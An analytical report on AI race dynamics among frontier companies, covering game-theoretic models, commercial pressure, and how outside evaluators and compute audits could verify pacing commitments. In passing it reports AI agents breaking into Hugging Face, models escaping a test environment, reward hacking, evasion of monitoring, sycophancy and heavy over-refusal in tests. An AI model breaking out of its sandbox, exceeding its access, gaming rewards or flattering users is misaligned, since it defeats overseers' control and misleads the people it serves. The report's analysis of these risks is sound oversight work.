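Han and colleagues have developed a series of evolutionary models of AI races since 2020. In these models, companies tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more and sometimes try another at random, rather than calculating the best one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) sets out the payoff rule for a single round. With three companies and the paper's settings, each company earns 0.33 if all are careful and 1.33 if all rush. If only one rushes, it earns 1.71 and the careful ones earn 0.14 each. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, they all earn more in the short run if all rush than if all are careful, and only the risk of a later setback makes care worthwhile.

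In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a two-player version online. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player in front at the end won a prize of 100. A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

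The researchers predicted, before collecting the data, that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, the best predictor was the rival's previous move. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high after the rival had done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often after a round in which both had played Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The setback in the game affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone.

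Pham and colleagues had seven AI models play the same race, with up to five players. The results differed across models, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could reproduce the rules but failed to track the state of the game, so their play is doubtful evidence of how executives would behave.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a richer kind of simulation, a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. Three facilitators looked back on 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. A race generally developed between the companies, which stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Good outcomes almost always required coordination, but cooperation was hard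 and usually happened only when a government imposed it. Deception was common even when the players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety.

These are the recollections of people who helped run the game. They designed it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and it starts from race-like conditions, so it can't show whether real companies are in such a race. It does suggest how people behave once they believe they are in one. It also casts some doubt on the winner-takes-all assumption in *Racing to the Precipice*, since several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time.

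## Commercial pressure from customers, investors and recruits

The race models depend heavily on the value of a head start, and the companies' sales, contracts and share listings in 2026 show where that value comes from. A better model brings in customers. Their payments, and money from investors who hope sales will grow, pay for the computing power that trains the next model. A company that slows down for safety could lose customers, investment and computing power, as well as researchers who want to work at the front of the field.

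### Short leads and customers who switch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within about two weeks, some investors were asking whether Anthropic still led the market for business AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Astra accounted for about 13 percent of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, a corporate expense platform, compared with about 8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to different companies' models, weekly spending on OpenAI's models exceeded spending on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

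The Ramp figures compare only one model from each company, and both sell others. OpenRouter's users are also unusually free to switch. Large companies do replace suppliers, though slowly enough that some investors thought Astra was no great threat. OpenAI's share of business usage fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 25 percent by late 2025, while Anthropic's reached 32 percent, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). Customers can also become competitors. Meta has been one of Anthropic's largest customers and wants to rely more on its own models.

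Any delay matters more when a company's lead is short. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but only about 6 percent of a two-year one. A frontier company can therefore lose first place through a delay that would be trivial in most industries.

### Paying for computing power

Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to the German stock analysis *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). But the company has committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

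One of the largest contracts is with a rival, SpaceXAI. Anthropic agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, the payments come to about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of what Anthropic earned per month in the third quarter. Delaying a model would not reduce these payments. A company signs such contracts because it expects sales to keep growing very fast, which requires models that customers prefer to its rivals'.

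The pressure comes more from companies' future finances than from their current cash. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing and still had $131 billion. He explains that its $80.7 billion loss for the first half of the year was mostly an accounting effect, because the company's rising value made it revalue notes it had issued to investors. Anthropic can clearly afford to wait six weeks, but it would struggle to pay for several hundred billion dollars of computing power if customers moved elsewhere for a year or two.

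OpenAI has the same problem with less revenue. In late 2025 it had $1.4 trillion in cloud commitments and forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. Google can draw on profits from its other businesses, yet it also announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026).

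| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, July 2026 | above $65 billion | above $40 billion |
| Valuation | about $1.63 trillion on the stock market (3 December 2026) | above $1.2 trillion, sought from private investors (autumn 2026) |
| Commitments for computing power and infrastructure | $900.9 billion (autumn 2026) | $1.4 trillion (late 2025) |
| Share listing | 19 November 2026 | possibly 2027 |

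### Anthropic's prospectus and its share price

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, Form S-1, describing the risks to investors. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, as quoted by Tech Trenches. It also warned that, because its models now help with its research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

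Lawyers write these sections to protect a company from lawsuits, so a risk on the list isn't a forecast. Mowshowitz found a more telling passage in the description of the business. By his reading, Anthropic's central plan is to "close the loop", which means recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. If he is right, Amodei wants Congress to put a speed limit on the process that his company has told investors it depends on. The two positions are consistent if the limit binds every AI company, but Anthropic would give up a lot by obeying such a limit alone.

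Shareholders can't easily vote Anthropic's managers out for being too cautious. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board, and the seven founders together control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Investors therefore exert pressure mainly through the price they will pay for shares. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and a day after the listing they traded at about 40 times the past year's sales, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). At that price, investors are paying mostly for future growth.

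Anthropic delayed its listing from October to November so that it could show investors its third-quarter results after Astra's release, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*. The Korea Times put the proceeds at $93.5 billion, though other reports range from $81 billion to $107.3 billion.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the six-week training delay. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because other events may have contributed to it. The index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced many funds to buy. There was also speculation about strong November sales, and news about Anthropic's work on encryption. Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4 percent on the same day without announcing any delay,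 as the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. Investors also already knew from the S-1 about a delay of more than a month.

The jump is therefore weak evidence of what investors think of safety, but it does show that a leading company can announce a short delay without a visible penalty. By 3 December the shares had reached a record $122.18, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. No listed AI company has tried a delay long enough to lose customers, which would be a harder test.

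### What it cost to hold back Mythos

Anthropic's longest known delay of a finished model was in 2026. It had its first Mythos-class models in February, but they were good enough at hacking that it gave them only to a limited set of partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. It released them generally in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei described the delay that October in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate who had criticised the company. Mowshowitz reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

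Amodei wrote that it would have been "much more economically rational" to release Mythos to everyone. He estimated that Anthropic had probably sacrificed a significant part of a several-month lead, but he gave no dollar figure, and there is none in the accounts. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters even though it withheld its best model from most customers until June, and might have grown faster otherwise. Growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to Astra, customers' dislike of several Claude models and problems with Fable's data retention. None of these is obviously a result of the Mythos delay.

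Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic has lost a lot by taking safety measures, but suspects that other considerations compelled it to take several of them. The episode is still the best evidence that a frontier company will sometimes give up part of its lead. It is also evidence that doing so can give others time to prepare, since Amodei says that many companies secured their systems before such models became widely available.

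### OpenAI waits to list, and Google keeps releasing

On 12 September, the day Amodei's first pacing essay appeared, Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, saying that concerns about AI safety made it a bad time. Waiting spares OpenAI from having to satisfy stock-market investors every quarter, but the company still needs money and has been seeking new private funding. Waiting was also easier than usual because Astra had just come out and was winning customers. OpenAI's later decision to pause some training is better evidence of restraint, since it slowed the work itself.

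Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, a market where Anthropic has been especially strong. Hassabis had expressed support for Amodei's proposals only a month before the first release.

Yet Anthropic was releasing models too. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for slower progress, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the listing. Anthropic postponed the training of a future model, and it has also put the general release of some newer models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. The training delay will affect sales only later, when customers start to expect the model that the training would have produced.

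### Does competition shorten testing?

Competition affects when companies release models and what their staff work on. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 impressed users, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, and the company paused projects on advertising, shopping and health so that staff could improve ChatGPT faster. In September 2026, three people told Reuters that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three days after The Straits Times carried the report. One of the sources said Anthropic was still evaluating the safety of its next model as part of that decision, so the timing alone doesn't show that it cut any tests.

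The most direct evidence on testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangers, where they had previously had several months. The report's sources, eight people familiar with the testing, blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That may well be true of routine checks, but it is less reassuring for dangers nobody has thought to look for, because people often find those only after working with a model for weeks.

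Companies also cut back on tests for reasons unrelated to competition. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that it had suspended some cybersecurity evaluations after models escaped from the test environment. To separate the effect of competition from other reasons, one would need to know how long each company tested each model and what it would have done without a rival close behind, neither of which the companies publish.

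### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but thinks companies can use the same forces to improve safety. When a recruit accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He sees similar effects with customers and the media.

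This is plausible, because researchers are scarce and a company has reason to act when candidates keep turning it down for the same reason. But the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and he doesn't say which practices changed as a result. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them.

The practices that rivals have copied provide a better test. Embedded evaluators are the clearest success. OpenAI followed Anthropic in using them though no law required it to, but both companies have limited the evaluators' access. Like Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google also publish informative reports on their models' risks. Safety frameworks are a weaker example. Many companies now have one, but Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* (2026) that shared pressure from regulators could explain this just as well. His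 point is supported by the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies made commitments at the urging of governments.

Other practices have hardly spread. Amodei says that, as far as he knows, Anthropic is still the only frontier company that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. Its filters against biological weapons also block some legitimate biology, and competitors have exploited this by advertising their own models as more permissive, which is a race to the bottom on that safeguard. Anthropic has kept the filters but dropped an earlier promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

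Rivals seem to copy practices that help with recruitment or reputation and lose few sales. They are much slower to copy practices that turn customers away, such as slowing down. The race to the top may therefore improve evaluation and reporting considerably but do little to slow development.

Amodei's strategy may even speed up the field. He concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Astra and Gemini 3, for example, each led a rival to hurry. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that some of them argue it has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

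One of the critics, Jacob Coxon, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, he came to think that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. He resigned, and on the day of the listing he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters. People like Coxon can push a company towards caution by joining or leaving it, but a company that wants to attract them by leading the field has to stay ahead of its competitors.

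Whether Anthropic has sped up the field on balance depends on what would have happened without it. OpenAI and Google would still have competed with each other, but Gan's model suggests that a third strong competitor can make all of them race much harder. Mowshowitz adds that, by Amodei's own account, the race to the top still works to some extent from second place. A company in second place would have less influence over its rivals, but would also put less pressure on them to hurry. Amodei evidently thinks the influence matters more than the added pressure, but the practices that have spread so far are too modest to show that he is right.

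### Do customers punish unsafe companies?

Competition could also make AI safer more directly, if customers leave companies whose products fail. Anthropic's success with businesses, including in industries with strict compliance rules, suggests that a reputation for care can attract customers. Some of its investors argued before the listing that a slower release schedule would not hurt near-term earnings, because demand for the existing models was so strong. If they are right, moderate caution costs companies less than executives fear.

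In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, in one of the most serious AI incidents so far. In September, OpenAI released Astra and gained customers. This is a rough test of whether a safety incident drives customers away. The attack may have cost OpenAI some sales that the figures don't show, but customers as a group plainly did not abandon it. The victim was another company, and a business choosing a coding tool could reasonably decide that Astra was the best one for its purposes.

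Customers react to problems that affect them directly, such as a filter that blocks a biologist's work. Their reactions can push a company to weaken a safeguard, and they do little to prevent catastrophes. Insurance may not create the missing incentive for caution. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. If so, companies and their customers could not use premiums to judge how much extra caution is worth.

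## What rivals cannot see: hidden information and verification

A company willing to slow down if its rivals do needs to know whether they have. It can buy access to a rival's finished model and test it the same day, but most of what matters for a slowdown happens earlier, inside the rival company. Economists call this information asymmetry, where one party knows something relevant, such as its own safety effort, that the other cannot observe. Five things are especially hard for a rival to see.

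- Unreleased models. Anthropic had Mythos-class models four months before most of its customers did. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the rate had hardly changed, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.
- Internal use. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research and development. The company has also analysed more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform.
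- Training plans, including when the next large run will start and how big it will be.
- Safety spending. Anthropic calculated that 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety in one week of July 2026. It chose the week and decided what counted as safety.
- Near misses, in which a model attempts something dangerous and fails, or someone stops it in time. The only trace may be in the company's own logs.

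### Why a promise that nobody can check earns no credit

Suppose company A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that company B will be careful. In the assurance game described earlier, A is careful only if it puts that chance above 50 percent, so it rushes. B now promises to be careful. A careful B would say this, but so would a B that intended to rush, because it gains if A slows down and faces no penalty for lying. A therefore learns nothing from the promise, and its estimate stays at 40 percent.

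If B was sincere, its caution slows it down while A rushes anyway. A sincere company that expects this has little reason to make the promise, or to be careful at all. A can work this out too, so it lowers its estimate further.

Now add an inspector who would catch a false promise with probability *d* and never accuses an honest company. If B passes the inspection, A's estimate rises to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 · (1 − *d*)),

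which is above one half once *d* is above one third. The inspector can miss most cheats and still persuade A to be careful. With four rivals the demands are much higher. A then needs to be about 84 percent sure of each one, and the inspector has to catch about 87 percent of false promises. Rough checks might be enough for a deal between two companies but not for one among five.

In some race models, a company takes more risks when it learns that a rival is close behind. In this respect, it is safer for an inspector to confirm that the rival has kept its promise than to publish the rival's latest scores.

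### Why companies hold back useful information

The most obvious reason companies hide information is that sharing it helps competitors. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures in November, Pachocki acknowledged in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they gave rivals "a clearer picture of where we stand". Frontier companies usually treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

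There is also a safety argument for some secrecy. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reprints a post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defending the company's heavy redactions to METR's study of its research speed. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show others how to go faster. Both reasons may be true, but outsiders can't tell how much each one influenced the redactions.

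Companies that disclose safety problems in detail can help attackers exploit weak safeguards and give plaintiffs evidence about accidents. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company's lawyers will notice that a fuller incident log can make such a list longer.

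Safety knowledge can be sorted roughly by how much it costs a company to share.

| Kind of knowledge | Main cost of sharing it | What companies have done |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods and alignment research | Small | Publish much of it |
| Test results for released models | Embarrassment | Publish them in risk reports |
| Incidents and near misses | Lawsuits, lost trust | Disclose some, often months later |
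| Weaknesses in safeguards | Help for attackers | Share them privately, with short public summaries |
| Capability and training figures | Rivals learn how far along the company is | Have begun to publish a few |
| Model architecture and the causes of faster progress | Rivals can copy them | Redact them, or withhold them even from evaluators |

A company can share the first two rows with everyone. But checking a promise about pace requires the capability and training figures, and perhaps some of the last row. Companies will rarely show this information to a competitor, so most proposals rely on a third party who sees it and tells the others only whether the company kept its promise.

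### Risk reports

In a risk report, a company argues that its own models are safe enough, and readers have to trust much of the evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR found that the section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the danger of models automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied substantially on material that the public could not see, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the review evidently had some effect.

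METR has also compared companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. A single evaluator could thus examine the internal models of four competitors in the same month. This is probably the closest thing yet to a common inspection, though it was a pilot and participation was voluntary.

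Zvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that its rival could see how the models themselves behaved.

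Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as planning attacks. It judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be about as well aligned as its own models, or better. Nearly all the models from both companies sometimes flattered users or agreed with them when they should not have.

OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in its tests of whether models make up facts. This kept their errors down but made them less useful. o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more wrong. The Claude models did well when a user's instructions conflicted with the developer's, but were somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

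Anthropic and OpenAI each published results favorable to the other, which is a good sign that competitors can test each other's models honestly. But they tested only models that were already on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results appeared, so the results were partly out of date by the time they were published. Anthropic also could not have learned from testing a finished model how OpenAI was using its unreleased models or when it planned to train the next one.

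### Embedded evaluators in practice

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. He modeled the idea on bank regulators, who post examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do.

Anthropic admits that the comparison between its evaluators and bank examiners is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't choose a different examiner. Even that power doesn't guarantee action. The Federal Reserve's own review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had failed to make the bank fix known problems quickly enough. An evaluator at an AI company can't order changes, and its only real sanction is to publish what it finds.

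This is why the main dispute was over the right to publish. As late as 5 October 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms that gave METR considerable freedom. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models.

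| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models (some unreleased), training data, monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
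| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

The Anthropic terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR is the only outside evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower work and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

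OpenAI's terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

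Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Those terms are better than the ones for a pilot at OpenAI in July and August, to which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI received a 61-page report on flaws in its monitoring system, but the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, as CNA reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

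The small number of embedded evaluators is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with a company's documents. Financial ties can also compromise evaluators' independence. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

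The companies fear that an evaluator could carry ideas to a rival, and one proposal would forbid anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. At Anthropic, the METR team already keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. These precautions are reasonable, particularly as METR had two security incidents of its own in 2026, but they also make it harder to compare companies. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, yet there may be no single person who can say which is moving faster.

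METR's November study of Anthropic, which is separate from the embedded programme and began before it, suggests what outsiders can expect. METR published its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that uncutnews.ch reprints in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. A rival with only this public information learns that Anthropic is speeding up but cannot check the estimate.

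### What could a speed limit measure?

Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, no longer looks like the natural thing to measure. It appealed because chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity. Several laws and proposals use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold, but Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically guessed too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said that Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵, and that he believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he can't see their data.

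A rough calculation shows why this makes monitoring harder. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A company with a million such chips could do the run in the same time on a tenth of them while the rest served customers, and someone monitoring its electricity use would see very little sign of it.

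In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) worries about how this affects international agreements that depend on monitoring every cluster big enough to train a dangerous model. The less compute such a model needs, the more clusters there are to monitor. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the strongest may have needed more compute.

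OpenAI would rather measure loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's model began producing groundbreaking mathematics when its loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. He would use loss, along with other measures, to set the capability thresholds that OpenAI has proposed.

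Loss measures only pretraining. Developers then improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan compared loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a scale that combines many benchmarks into a single score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models:

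| Model | Loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that companies could game such a limit, or respond by doing more reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning could be worse for safety, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its reward rather than do what people want.

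The opposite error is also possible. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but measures of capability have not accelerated nearly as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Researchers disagree about why. Pachocki points out that loss has an unknown floor, and that as models approach it, smaller improvements in loss will mean bigger leaps in intelligence.

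Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability after all training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. He would add embedded evaluators and a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes. This approach tracks the actual danger more closely but is harder for a rival to check. The AECI relies mostly on Anthropic's private tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to the notes titled *Epoch AI*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators are also finding the best models harder to measure. A shared limit on capability would probably require every company to host the same evaluator, or evaluators who use the same private tests.

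### Auditing all of a company's computing power

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, avoid the problem of small training runs by counting everything a company's chips do. The company logs each job's chip-hours and who ran it. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, safety work and capabilities research. The company publishes each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks the figures. In one illustration, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent.

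The company would also publish descriptions of about 30 projects that it says are not capabilities research, sampled at random in proportion to their compute. If 10 percent of that compute were going to disguised capabilities work, the sample would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one such project. If it were 2 percent, the chance would be only 45 percent. The auditor would also have to recognise the project from its description.

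It may be difficult to tell safety research from capabilities research, because a better way to train models to follow instructions can make them both safer and more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say that doubtful cases should count as capabilities work. Nobody could game a rule that counted everything a company does, but companies then couldn't shift their computing power to safety. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic scheme, for instance by using computers outside the audit. They think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. An audit that accurate would easily reveal whether a company had cut capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent, but not from 24 to 20.

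### How to confirm a six-week delay

Anthropic says it has moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. An outsider would need several kinds of evidence to confirm this.

The outsider would first check the original date, looking for plans, chip reservations and messages from before the decision that show a November start. The prospectus helps a little, since it shows that by 26 October Anthropic had decided to delay by more than a month. But a company can announce that it is delaying a start date it would have missed anyway, so the outsider would also want to know whether the data, code and chips would have been ready in November.

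The outsider would also need job logs from every cluster Anthropic uses, to show that no such run began early. These must include the capacity it rents from SpaceXAI and others, and the isolated clusters on which it now trains sensitive models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The outsider could compare the logs with the suppliers' bills to find any unlogged chip-hours. Six weeks is long enough to hide a whole run, because 100,000 chips would finish 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days at the rate calculated above.

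The outsider would then have to judge how much later the run will finish because of the delay, since Anthropic's smaller experiments have continued. If the run would have taken 100 days, and experiments done during the delay shorten it to 80, it will finish 22 days late instead of 42. Comparing how Anthropic used its chips and staff before and after November would show how much of this research Anthropic did during the delay. Finally, someone would have to record the actual start in January.

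METR could probably do much of this with the access it already has. It would need to see only when the run started and what else the chips were doing, not the model's architecture. The original plan would be the hardest part to verify, because nobody can prove from logs what a company would have done otherwise.

A rule is easier to check if it starts from an event, such as the end of a model's training. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after that before using the model for capabilities research, and Anthropic now waits 14. Anyone with access to the logs can see whether such research used the model before the wait ended. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei doesn't say who checks the 14 days or whether anyone will publish the logs. Anthropic could answer that objection by letting METR check the wait and publish the logs.

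## Distrust between the companies and their record of promises

Better inspection does little to resolve some kinds of distrust between AI companies, because an inspector can establish what a company has done but not what it will do under pressure. Suppose METR confirms that Anthropic put off its next training run until January. OpenAI could accept the finding and still see no reason to slow down. It might suspect that Anthropic wants rules that protect its lead, or think that Anthropic means well but can't control its own models. It might also expect Anthropic to stop holding back as soon as a competitor wins over its customers.

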